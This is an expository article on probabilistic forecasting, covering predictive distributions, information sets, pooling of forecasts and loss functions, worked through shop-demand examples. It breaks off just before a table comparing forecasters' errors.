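# Forecasting as estimating the probability distribution of a future value

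## Forecasts, history and conditional distributions

Forecasting means estimating something that nobody can yet observe, most often the future value of a quantity with a recorded past, such as a shop's sales next week, tomorrow's wind speed or next year's inflation. Most forecasts that reach the public consist of a single number. In probabilistic forecasting, the forecast is a probability distribution over the possible future values, called the predictive distribution. A shop's past sales leave next week's sales uncertain, so the distribution describes which values are more likely than others. A single figure, or a range such as 480 to 540, is a summary of that distribution.

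Forecasters rarely dispute this premise. Tao Hong, who works on forecasting for electric utilities, listed it first in *three must know basics* (2013): forecasting deals with randomness, so "the sun will rise tomorrow" does not count as a forecast, and the output should be a density, an interval, a quantile or a forecast under a stated scenario. Hong added that the expected value remains the usual output because many decision processes cannot yet take probabilities as inputs.

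A forecast also differs from a goal, which is what somebody would like to happen. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online OTexts textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, including historical data and knowledge of coming events. A shopkeeper who must sell 600 units to cover the rent can't infer from that how many customers will come.

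### Demand at a shop

Suppose a shop sells one product, and let $Y$ be the number of units customers will ask for tomorrow. $Y$ is a random variable, meaning a quantity with several possible values and probabilities attached to them. It measures demand rather than sales, because a shop that runs out sells less than its customers wanted. Suppose also that over many days demand follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20. These figures come from *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting.

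The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for every number $y$ the probability that demand turns out no higher than $y$:

$$F(y) = P(Y \le y).$$

Here $F(520)$ is about 0.84, so demand is at most 520 on roughly five days in six. Subtracting two values of $F$ gives the probability of any range. For example, the chance of demand between 490 and 510 is $F(510) - F(490)$, or about 38.3%. A forecast of 500 is therefore off by more than ten units on most days, even though no other single number would be closer on average.

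The density is the slope of the CDF, and the area under the density curve between two values is the probability that demand falls between them. At 500 units the density is about 0.02 per unit, so the probability of selling 500 units, taken as the range from 499.5 to 500.5, is about 2%. The density is not itself a probability, and its height depends on the unit. If the shop counted in dozens, the density would be twelve times as high.

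The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF, so it maps a probability to a value. The 90% quantile is the value that demand stays below with probability 0.9. Here it is about 526, so a shopkeeper who stocks 526 units can serve every customer on about nine days in ten. The 50% quantile is the median, which equals the mean for a symmetric curve like this one.

### Bringing in the history

So far the distribution describes all days alike, but a forecaster usually knows something about the particular day. Suppose the shopkeeper has records for 300 days, each with the demand of the day before. Demand exceeded 520 on 48 of the 300 days, or 16%. Sixty of the days followed a day with demand above 517, and demand exceeded 520 on 25 of those 60, or 42%. The 42% is a conditional probability, equal to the share of days that meet both conditions (25 in 300) divided by the share that followed a day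 with demand above 517 (60 in 300). Repeating the calculation with every other threshold in place of 520 gives a conditional distribution, which is the distribution of one quantity given the known value of another.

Counting works for a coarse condition such as "after a busy day". For an exact one, such as "after a day with demand of 540", the records may hold no matching day at all, and the forecaster needs a model. The following rule would produce records much like the shopkeeper's:

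$$Y_{t+1} = 500 + 0.6\,(Y_t - 500) + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Each day's demand is 500 plus 60% of the previous day's departure from 500, plus a random disturbance $\varepsilon$ that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 16 and independent of everything before it. The long-run variance (the square of the standard deviation) is $0.6^2 \times 400 + 256 = 400$, so the bell curve for all days still has a standard deviation of 20. But if today's demand was 540, tomorrow's has a normal distribution with mean $500 + 0.6 \times 40 = 524$ and standard deviation 16. The chance of demand above 540 is then 16% tomorrow, compared with about 2% on a day we know nothing about.

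The general notation follows the same pattern. Let $T$ be the present, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the values observed so far, and $Y_{T+h}$ the value $h$ steps ahead, where $h$ is the horizon. Lower case marks what has happened and upper case what has not. Let $I_T$ be the information set, everything that the forecaster conditions on at time $T$: the past values, covariates (explanatory variables with known values, such as the price), and future facts already settled, such as a public holiday next Monday. The information set contains nothing that comes to light only after $T$. The object that a forecaster wants to estimate is then

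$$F_{T+h|T}(y) = P(Y_{T+h} \le y \mid I_T),$$

the probability, given what the forecaster knows now, that the value $h$ steps ahead will be no higher than $y$. In *The statistical forecasting perspective*, another part of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, the name for this object is the "forecast distribution". The textbook's symbol for the point forecast, $\hat{y}_{T+h|T}$, stands for the mean or the median of that distribution.

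The vertical bar in $T+h|T$ matters because the conditional distribution changes with the horizon $h$. After a day with demand of 540, applying the shop's rule twice gives a mean of $500 + 0.36 \times 40 = 514.4$ for the day after tomorrow. The variance is $0.36 \times 256 + 256 \approx 348$, because 60% of tomorrow's disturbance carries over to the following day, which also has its own disturbance. The forecasts are as follows.

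| Day | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of outcomes | Chance of demand above 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow ($h=1$) | 524 | 16.0 | 503 to 545 | 16% |
| In two days ($h=2$) | 514 | 18.7 | 490 to 538 | 8.5% |
| In a week ($h=7$) | 501 | 20.0 | 475 to 527 | 2.6% |
| Any day, nothing known | 500 | 20.0 | 474 to 526 | 2.3% |

Within a week the busy day has almost no effect on the forecast. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos likewise note that sales next month could take a much narrower range of values than sales in the same month next year, and that the variation usually shrinks as the event approaches. How fast the variation grows with the horizon depends on the series. If the whole of each departure in the shop's demand carried over to the next day, with 1 in place of 0.6, the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the horizon, reaching 42 units after a week, and would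 never level off. A forecaster who covers several horizons must therefore estimate a distribution for each. In the exercise in *A simple example*, from the same textbook as the shop's first two figures, the reader uses fifty weeks of simulated demand to forecast weeks 51 to 60, which makes ten forecasts, each with its own spread.

In the imaginary shop, we can read the conditional distribution off the rule. Outside it, nobody sees that distribution, so the forecaster issues an estimate of it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, used separate symbols for the two. On each occasion $t$, the outcome is a random draw from a distribution $G_t$, and the forecaster issues a predictive distribution $F_t$ using no more information than went into $G_t$. An ideal forecaster is one for whom $F_t = G_t$ every time. The paper stresses that $G_t$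 is hypothetical in practice, and it allows $F_t$ to come from expert opinion as well as statistical algorithms. *Choice under uncertainty* cites a survey by Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) in which 29% of professional forecasters relied on statistical methods alone, 16% on judgment alone, and 55% on a mixture of the two.

### Points, quantiles, intervals and whole distributions

With today's demand at 540, the shopkeeper could issue tomorrow's forecast in several forms. A point forecast gives one number, 524. Any point forecast comes from the distribution through a functional, a rule that turns a distribution into a number. The mean and the median are both functionals, and for a lopsided distribution they differ, so "the forecast is 524" is incomplete until one knows which rule produced it. (Which rule suits a given user depends on the loss function, the cost of being wrong in each direction.)

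A quantile forecast gives the value that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. Tomorrow's 90% quantile is 545, and a shopkeeper deciding how much to stock may want that number rather than the mean.

An interval forecast gives two numbers and the probability that the outcome falls between them. The usual 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, here from 503 to 545. Other intervals can have the same probability; "anything up to 537" also has an 80% chance of being right. A prediction interval is for the value itself, not the average. Three hundred days of records would give the shop's long-run mean to within about 5 units either way, with 95% confidence, but the 95% prediction interval for a day about which one knows nothing would still extend 39 units either way, and a longer record would barely narrow it. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, wrote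 that such intervals are meant to indicate the likely uncertainty in point forecasts, and warned that in practice they tend to be too narrow, because models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data would suggest.

A distribution forecast gives the whole curve, such as a normal distribution with mean 524 and standard deviation 16. The other forms can be derived from it, but not the reverse. Suppose a second forecaster gives the same point forecast for tomorrow's demand, 524, and the same 80% interval, 503 to 545, but uses a curve with heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). The chance that demand passes 580 is about 1 in 4,300 under the first forecast and about 1 in 100 under the second. That difference would matter to a shop planning for a rush, but neither the point forecast nor the interval shows it. Adding quantiles helps only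 within the range they cover, so nine quantiles from 10% to 90% still leave the outer tails unspecified.

Some software adds a variance forecast, which gives the expected spread but yields an interval only if the forecaster assumes a shape for the distribution. The documentation of sktime, an open-source Python library for time series, describes all these forms and notes that practitioners often confuse them.

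### Where the view came from

The contrast between estimating a number and estimating a distribution is older than modern forecasting research. Stephen Stigler, a historian of statistics, discussed it in a 1975 paper, *The Transition from Point to Distribution Estimation*. In forecasting, the usual reference is Philip Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), written for the 150th anniversary of the Royal Statistical Society. It set out what Dawid called the prequential approach to statistical theory. His slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* explain the word as a blend of "probabilistic" or "predictive" with "sequential". The approach judges a statistical method by its record of forecasting each observation in turn from the earlier ones.

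Gneiting and colleagues credit Dawid with the principle that forecasts should take the form of probability distributions over future events. They argue for it on the grounds that forecasts reduce uncertainty but do not in general remove it. This uncertainty explains why a distribution is the fuller answer, but it does not by itself show that every user needs the fuller answer. The economist Clive Granger had approached the question from the users' side in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (1999). He concluded that the conditional mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations, and that econometricians generally need to supply the whole conditional distribution.

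By 2007 probabilistic forecasting had become more common in practice. Gneiting and colleagues pointed to two decades of work in meteorology, the predictive distributions in the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report, and financial risk management, where the quantity of interest is a portfolio's future value. Bayesian statisticians were also producing many predictive distributions, using simulation methods that represent each distribution as a sample of possible outcomes.

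Regression has the same target, without any reference to time. Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann (2012) write in *Conditional Transformation Models* that the "ultimate goal of regression analysis" is information about the conditional distribution of the response given the explanatory variables, $P(Y \le y \mid X = x)$. Replacing $X = x$ with the information set and $Y$ with a future value gives the forecaster's target. They add that most established regression models fall short of this goal. In such models, the response is a signal plus a noise term that does not depend on the explanatory variables, so those variables can shift the mean of the distribution but not change its spread or shape. The shop's rule has the same limitation. Today's demand moves the centre of tomorrow's distribution, but the standard deviation is 16 whether today was busy or quiet. A shop where demand is also more erratic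 during busy spells would need a richer model.

Tilmann Gneiting and Matthias Katzfuss reviewed much of this work in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (2014). They define a probabilistic forecast as a predictive probability distribution over future quantities or events of interest. The aim, they write, is to make these distributions as sharp (concentrated) as possible given the available information, while keeping them calibrated, so that the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

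## The target depends on what the forecaster knows

After a day with demand of 540, the shopkeeper's forecast for tomorrow has a mean of 524 and a standard deviation of 16. A supplier who knows how the shop's demand generally behaves, but has not seen today's figure, would forecast a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20. Both forecasts are correct because they use different information sets, and each information set has its own conditional distribution. A description of the predictive distribution of tomorrow's demand is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the forecaster knows.

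### One outcome, several correct forecasts

Suppose that tomorrow's demand, measured as a departure from its usual level in some convenient unit, is

$$Y = A + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is the effect of the weather, $B$ the effect of an event in the neighbourhood, and $\varepsilon$ everything else. The three parts are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in symbols $N(0,1)$. Ann has looked up the weather and knows $A$. Ben organises the event and knows $B$.

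Variances of independent quantities add, so a forecaster who knows neither part should issue $N(0,3)$. Ann should issue $N(A,2)$, because she doesn't know $B$ or $\varepsilon$, and Ben should issue $N(B,2)$. A forecaster who knows both parts should issue $N(A+B,1)$. The middle 90% of a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the 90% interval is 5.70 wide for a forecaster who knows neither part, 4.65 for Ann or Ben, and 3.29 for one who knows both.

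Take a day on which $A$ and $B$ both happen to equal 1. The chance that demand exceeds 2 is 12% for the uninformed forecaster, 24% for Ann and 50% for the forecaster who knows both parts. All three figures are right, and with enough records one could confirm them by counting. Demand exceeds 2 on 12% of all days, on 24% of the days with $A = 1$, and on half of the days with $A = 1$ and $B = 1$. Tomorrow belongs to all three groups of days. (Somebody who also knew $\varepsilon$ would issue a single value with certainty. Whether some privileged "true" distribution exists short of that point is a separate question.)

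Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, gave this idea a formal setting, the prediction space. It is a joint probability model for the outcome and all the forecasts of it. Each forecaster $i$ has an information set $I_i$, which covers data, expertise, theories and assumptions, and the forecast $F_i$ may depend on nothing outside it. A forecast is ideal relative to $I_i$ if

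$$F_i(y) = P(Y \le y \mid I_i) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Gneiting and Katzfuss work in the same setting. The definition of an ideal forecaster is less strict than the 2007 one of Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, which required the forecast to match the distribution that generates the outcome. In the example, only $N(A+B,1)$ meets the 2007 definition, but Ann, Ben and the uninformed forecaster are also ideal under the newer one.

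For forecasts made repeatedly over time, Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, separate the past outcomes, which every forecaster can see, from the information each forecaster has learned privately. They call a forecast cross-ideal if it equals the conditional distribution given all the forecasters' information combined. Of the forecasts above, only $N(A+B,1)$ is cross-ideal with respect to Ann and Ben.

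The target depends on the information a forecaster uses, which may be less than the information available. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) analysed a dataset in which 416 undergraduates guessed the weights of 20 people from the same photographs. The paper attributes the wide differences between guesses to students picking up on different information in the photographs.

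Some forecasts are not correct for any information set. Suppose Ann misreads the sign of the weather effect and issues $N(-A,2)$. Averaged over many days, her distributions match the distribution of demand, $N(0,3)$, but her 90% intervals contain the outcome only 66% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan show that a sign-reversed forecast of this kind is not ideal relative to any information set, because an ideal forecast is always calibrated. The uninformed forecaster's 90% intervals are wider than Ann's, but they contain the outcome 90% of the time.

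### Why more information narrows the forecast on average

The law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid A)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid A]).$$

The first term on the right is the average variance of Ann's predictive distribution, and the second is the variance of her forecast's mean from day to day. In the example, this gives $3 = 2 + 1$ for Ann and $3 = 1 + 2$ for a forecaster who knows both parts. The total does not change, so when information reduces the average variance, it increases the variance of the mean by the same amount. Since the second term can't be negative, the average variance can't rise when the forecaster learns something. The same identity holds if every term is conditional on what the forecaster already knew, so the result also applies to each further piece of information.

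An informed forecaster's means should therefore vary more than an uninformed forecaster's. Satopää and colleagues prove this for calibrated forecasts of a mean, and note that it conflicts with the habit of treating variation among forecasts as noise. The uninformed forecaster may be perfectly calibrated while issuing the same mean every day, whereas the mean $A+B$ has a variance of 2.

More information narrows the forecast on average, but not in every case. In the example, the reduction in variance is the same every day, because the variance of these normal distributions does not depend on the values of $A$ and $B$. Other kinds of news can widen a forecast. A shopkeeper who learns that a rail strike may go ahead tomorrow should become less sure of demand. Strähl and Ziegel give a case in which the outcome is $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and $\sigma^2$ is random. One forecaster knows $\sigma^2$ and issues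 the normal distribution. Another knows only the distribution of $\sigma^2$ and issues a Student's t distribution. Both are ideal. With ten degrees of freedom, the t distribution has a variance of 1.25, which is also the average of $\sigma^2$. In about 37% of cases $\sigma^2$ exceeds 1.25, and the better-informed forecaster issues the distribution with the larger variance.

Variance is a crude measure of forecast quality, and Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove a more general result. They compare two ideal forecasters, meaning that each issues the correct conditional distribution given what they know, where one knows everything the other knows and possibly more. A strictly proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster issues the distribution the outcome comes from. Under such a rule, the forecaster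 with the larger information set has the lower expected penalty. The two tie only if their distributions always coincide, which happens when the extra information doesn't help predict the outcome beyond what the smaller set already implies. The result holds because, given the larger information set, the conditional distribution has a lower expected penalty than any other distribution, including the one the less-informed forecaster issues.

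The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is one such rule. For an ideal normal forecast, its expected value is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{\pi}$, so it is 0.98 with no information, 0.80 for Ann, and 0.56 with both parts known.

Extra information can fail to improve a forecast's score if only a single number from the distribution is scored. In an example from Holzmann and Eulert, demand is $N(0,1)$ on half of all days and $N(-1.28,\,4)$ on the other half. Both distributions have the same 90% quantile, 1.28. Learning which kind of day tomorrow will be therefore doesn't change the 90% quantile forecast, but it greatly improves the forecast of the whole distribution.

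The result applies only to nested information sets, so it does not rank Ann against Ben. It also applies only to ideal forecasters, because a forecaster who misuses extra data can do worse. If Ann learns $B$ but believes its effect is twice as large as it is, she issues $N(A+2B,1)$, and her expected CRPS is 0.82, slightly worse than when she knew nothing about $B$. Holzmann and Eulert therefore assume that errors of this kind are negligible when they turn the result into a statistical test.

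### Averaging forecasts

Now suppose the shopkeeper knows neither $A$ nor $B$, but has received Ann's distribution and Ben's. The most common way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the distributions. With equal weights, the pooled probability of any event is halfway between Ann's probability and Ben's.

The variance of an equal mixture is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means around their average. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) uses this identity to separate average uncertainty from disagreement in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Here the individual variances are both 2 and the disagreement is $(A-B)^2/4$, which averages 0.5, so the pool's average variance is 2.5. But the pool's mean is $(A+B)/2$, and the outcome differs from it by $(A+B)/2 + \varepsilon$, which has a variance of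 only $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. Although Ann and Ben together know more than either does alone, the pool's 90% intervals are wider on average than either's own, at 5.1, and contain the outcome 96% of the time.

The excess has two sources. Ann's variance of 2 includes one unit for her ignorance of $B$, and Ben's includes one unit for his ignorance of $A$. The pool keeps both allowances, even though the shopkeeper now has information about both parts. The pool also counts the disagreement between Ann and Ben as further uncertainty, although they disagree only because each knows something the other doesn't.

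Gneiting and Ranjan prove that this happens in general. If a forecast is calibrated, the probability it gave to values up to the one that occurred is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a variance of 1/12. The pool's probability is the weighted average of the individual ones. Averaging quantities with the same variance reduces the variance unless they always agree, so the pool's probabilities cluster around 1/2, and outcomes land in its tails less often than it implies. No linear pool of distinct ideal forecasts, with positive weights, can therefore be ideal given those forecasts. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the degree of underconfidence depends on how much the forecasters disagree.

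Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities helps a little. In the example, it gives $N((A+B)/2,\,2)$, whose 90% intervals still contain the outcome 94% of the time. Krüger finds that quantile averaging can be better calibrated than the linear pool but has a similar theoretical defect.

Recalibration corrects the width using past pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The shopkeeper compares the pool with past outcomes, finds that they have a variance of 1.5 around its mean, and issues $N((A+B)/2,\,1.5)$ from then on. The intervals now contain the outcome 90% of the time. The table below compares this forecast with the others.

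| Forecast | Average variance | Average width of 90% interval | Outcomes inside it | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known, $N(0,3)$ | 3 | 5.70 | 90% | 0.98 |
| Ann, $N(A,2)$ | 2 | 4.65 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Equal pool of Ann and Ben | 2.5 | 5.14 | 96% | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated, $N((A+B)/2,\,1.5)$ | 1.5 | 4.03 | 90% | 0.69 |
| Both parts known, $N(A+B,1)$ | 1 | 3.29 | 90% | 0.56 |

Gneiting and Ranjan study two practical versions of the repair. The spread-adjusted pool multiplies the spread of each component around its median by a common factor before averaging. In the example, a factor of 0.71 would reduce the average variance to 1.5. The beta-transformed pool passes the pooled probabilities through a flexible curve fitted to past data. They tried both on two-day-ahead forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, built from eight runs of a regional weather model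 that differed in their initial and boundary conditions. The estimated spread factor was 0.77, and the fitted curve turned a pooled probability of 5% into about 2%. Over 559 test days, the plain pool had a better average score than any of its eight components, and both repaired pools scored better still.

Recalibration corrects the width of the pooled forecast but not its centre. On the day with $A = B = 1$, Ann and Ben both forecast $N(1,2)$, so the pool is also $N(1,2)$, and the recalibrated version is $N(1,\,1.5)$. Someone who combined Ann's and Ben's information would forecast $N(2,1)$. The recalibrated pool gives demand above 2 a probability of 21%, although demand exceeds 2 on half of such days. Any weighted average of the two means is 1, and this error in the centre accounts for most of the loss from pooling in the table.

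It is better to combine the forecasters' information than their forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan call this the theoretically optimal strategy, but quote Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) on why it is usually impractical: there may be too much data, companies keep secrets, and experts often can't say what their opinions are based on. The realistic aim is the conditional distribution of the outcome given the forecasts. In the example, this loses no information, because Ann's forecast reveals $A$ and Ben's reveals $B$.

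For normal distributions, Satopää and colleagues derive the best combination from the variances of the forecasts and the covariances between them. When the forecasts are independent, as Ann's and Ben's are, the formula adds their departures from the overall mean, which gives $A+B$. When the forecasts share information, it gives less than the full sum. Suppose Ann and Ben also both know a component $C$ of demand, again $N(0,1)$, so that their means are $C+A$ and $C+B$. The best combined mean is then two-thirds of their sum, and the remaining variance is 1.33 rather than 1, because the shopkeeper can't tell which part of each number is shared. In the two prediction polls that Satopää and colleagues analysed, combinations of this kind were more accurate than the usual averages. Averaging makes sense when forecasters all measure the same thing with independent errors, but it loses information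 when they know different things.

Sometimes forecasts reveal nothing about the information behind them. If Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private, each correctly gives a 50% chance that the coins match. No formula can improve on 50% using only these two forecasts, yet Ann and Ben would know the answer if they shared their results. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) therefore treats the forecast based on everyone's information as an upper bound on what any method of combining forecasts can achieve.

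Linear pools still work well in practice. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes them as widespread in econometrics and also used in meteorology. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, report that the official US influenza forecast combines all the competing teams' forecasts, and that in many problems equal weights beat more sophisticated ones. Gneiting and Ranjan explain that real forecasts are rarely ideal and often too narrow, in which case the pool's extra width helps. Krüger shows that under the CRPS and related scores, the pool beats the average score of its components by exactly the amount of their disagreement, whatever the outcome. In the table, that is the gap between 0.80 and 0.71. A forecaster with little past data therefore has good reason to use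 a plain pool, while one with plenty should probably recalibrate it.

### What more information would remove

Ben could remove one of the two units of Ann's variance by telling her $B$, but he could not remove the other. Machine-learning researchers usually call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but looking in a dictionary would settle only the second.

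In the example, the line between the two kinds of uncertainty seems sharp only because we assumed that nobody can learn $\varepsilon$. Real records don't show which part of the variation is unlearnable. If part of $\varepsilon$ turned out to be the effect of a competitor's prices, anybody who looked up those prices could remove that part too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise the same difficulty. Two groups that overlap when described by one feature may separate completely when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) make the distinction depend on the modeller. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

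It also matters which data one gathers. If Ann did not already know the distribution $N(A,2)$ exactly, another thousand days of weather and sales records would help her estimate it more precisely, but they would never bring the variance below 2, whereas one call to Ben would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a version of this point against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data can remove. Suppose the left of two machines prints 0 or 1 at random, while the right one always prints the same unknown digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the records come from the left machine, and the task is to forecast the right one. More records from the left machine do not help, but a single observation of the right machine removes all the uncertainty. Young concludes that one can call uncertainty reducible only relative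 to a stated way of acquiring data.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too many meanings, and proposes deriving measures of uncertainty from a particular decision and its loss function instead. The example partly supports this. If Ann has to order stock tonight and can't ask anyone, $N(A,2)$ contains everything relevant to her order, and it doesn't matter which half of the variance is removable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced decisions, but find the distinction useful when one can wait or look for more information. If Ann can phone Ben before she orders, she needs to know that the call would shorten her 90% interval from 4.65 to 3.29, and that nobody she could phone would shorten it further.

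## Why aim at the whole distribution rather than one number

Ann has to turn her distribution for tomorrow's demand into one order. Most users of forecasts also have to settle on a single action, and many would be content with a single number if it were the right one. The usual argument for issuing the whole distribution is that the future value remains uncertain even to somebody who knows the whole history, and that users lose different amounts when they are wrong. The best action for each user is therefore a functional of the conditional distribution, and the functional differs from user to user. So a forecaster who issues the distribution gives every user what they need, while one who issues a single number helps only the users whose losses that number fits.

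### From a loss to an action

Let $L(a,y)$ be the loss of a user who takes action $a$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. A user who believes the predictive distribution $F$ and wants the lowest loss on average should choose

$$a_F = \arg\min_a E_F[L(a,Y)],$$

the action with the smallest expected loss when $Y$ follows $F$. Statisticians call it the Bayes act. It depends on the history only through $F$, so it is a functional of $F$, and the loss function determines which one.

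The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must buy stock before knowing the demand and can't keep what is left over. Suppose a baker and a florist face the same demand, normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and both charge 10 dollars per item. A pie costs the baker 2 dollars to make, and a bouquet costs the florist 8. If a seller already has $x$ items, one more brings in 10 dollars with probability $1-F(x)$ and costs $c$ dollars whether or not it sells. It is worth adding as long as $10\,(1-F(x)) > c$, so the seller should stop where

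$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{c}{10}.$$

The baker should therefore stock the 80% quantile, $100 + 0.84 \times 20 = 116.8$, and the florist the 20% quantile, 83.2. The table shows the average daily profit from three possible orders.

| Items stocked | Baker's profit | Florist's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 83.2 | 643 | 144 |
| 100 | 720 | 120 |
| 116.8 | 744 | 43 |

Stocking the mean costs each seller about 24 dollars a day, even though 100 is an accurate forecast of the mean. Stocking the amount the other seller orders costs each about 101 dollars a day. A forecaster who knew the production costs could send each seller the right number, but one who didn't could send both the same distribution, and each seller could read off its own quantile.

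### Which number suits which loss

A point forecast is itself a kind of action, with the error measure as its loss. Under squared error the best forecast is the mean, because

$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-x)^2,$$

and only the second term depends on the forecast $x$. Under absolute error it is the median. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error whenever the outcome lies below it and reduces the error whenever the outcome lies above it, and the two effects balance when half the probability lies on each side.

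The pinball loss treats the two directions differently:

$$S_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if } x \ge y,\\ \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } x < y. \end{cases}$$

By the same balancing argument, the best forecast under the pinball loss is the $\alpha$-quantile. The baker loses 2 dollars on every surplus pie and forgoes 8 dollars on every missing one, so the baker's loss is ten times the pinball loss with $\alpha = 0.8$.

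The mean and median of a symmetric bell curve are equal, so the choice of loss matters less. Suppose instead that demand is 80 plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean 20, so it never falls below 80 but has a long upper tail. The mean is still 100 and the standard deviation still 20. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) works out the best forecast under a range of losses, and applying those results to this distribution gives six different forecasts.

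| Loss | Functional | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 100 |
| Absolute error | Median | 93.9 |
| Absolute percentage error | Median after weighting each value $y$ by $1/y$ | 91.6 |
| Pinball loss, $\alpha=0.8$ (the baker) | 80% quantile | 112.2 |
| Pinball loss, $\alpha=0.2$ (the florist) | 20% quantile | 84.5 |
| 1 for missing by more than 5 units, otherwise 0 | Midpoint of the ten-unit range with the most probability | 85 |

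For some users the mean is enough. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, points out that when the cost is linear in the unknown quantity, the conditional distribution affects the decision only through its mean. A courier who wants the lowest average fuel bill needs only the mean cost of each route. Gneiting also recalls Granger's 1969 theorem that the centre of the predictive distribution is the best forecast, whatever the exact loss, if the loss depends only on the size of the error and grows with it, and the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. So a single number can serve many users, but only if they all care equally about errors in both directions and the distribution is symmetric.

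The mean can also be a poor description of what will happen. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Sensory Data with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2019) made many noisy copies of one short series, with a next value of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the other 20%. They trained a simple neural network to forecast that value with the usual squared-error loss. Its forecasts settle around 0.8, a value that never occurs, and further training can't improve them. They use this example to motivate their method, a network that generates samples from the conditional distribution.

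The example is slightly unfair, because the mean of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1 equals the probability of a 1. Anyone who knows that 0 and 1 are the only possible values can therefore recover the entire distribution from the forecast of 0.8. The example still shows that the best forecast under squared error may be an impossible value. When the possible values are less restricted, the mean loses information. A mean of 8 could come from a machine that always produces 8 items a day, or from one that produces 10 on four days out of five and breaks down and produces none on the fifth.

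### One distribution for every user

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), three economists writing on how to evaluate density forecasts, gave the argument its best-known formal statement. If a predictive distribution is the correct one, every user prefers it to any other forecast, whatever their loss function. The proof takes one line. Let $G$ be the distribution the outcome comes from and $F$ any other forecast. Then

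$$E_G[L(a_G,Y)] \le E_G[L(a_F,Y)],$$

because $a_G$ is by definition the action with the lowest expected loss under $G$. The result holds for every $L$ at once, and the forecaster doesn't need to know any of them. "Correct" here is relative to an information set, as it was for Ann and Ben, and the preference is weak. The courier gains nothing from the correct distribution over another with the same mean.

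The theorem does not cover forecasts that are only close to correct. Suppose demand is again normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the sellers must choose between two wrong forecasts. The narrow forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 5, and the high forecast has the right standard deviation but a mean of 106. A grocer whose goods cost 5 dollars and sell for 10 should stock the median. The narrow forecast gets the median right and costs the grocer nothing, while the high one costs about 4 dollars a day. The baker would order 104 under the narrow forecast and lose about 13 dollars a day relative to the best order, but would order 123 under the high forecast and lose only about 2. No ranking of the two forecasts suits both sellers. Diebold, Gunther and Tay made the same point about incorrect forecasts in general. Real forecasts are never exactly correct, so this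 gap in the theorem is the weakest part of the argument.

### Why "a forecast" is not a complete request

The same table of losses explains why forecasters with the same distribution can report different numbers. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), who observed that surveys ask forecasters for their best prediction without defining "best". Some may report a mean, others a median, and others a quantile that suits their own asymmetric losses. Scoring all the answers with one error measure therefore partly measures how each forecaster interpreted the question.

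Gneiting shows how badly this can go by simulating the daily value of a volatile asset. Each day's value is the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_t^2$, which equals a fifth of the previous day's value plus three quarters of the previous day's variance plus 0.05. The average value is 1. A statistician, who knows this process and the current variance, forecasts the conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. An optimist forecasts 5 every day, and a pessimist 0.05. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days. Percentage error divides the miss by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

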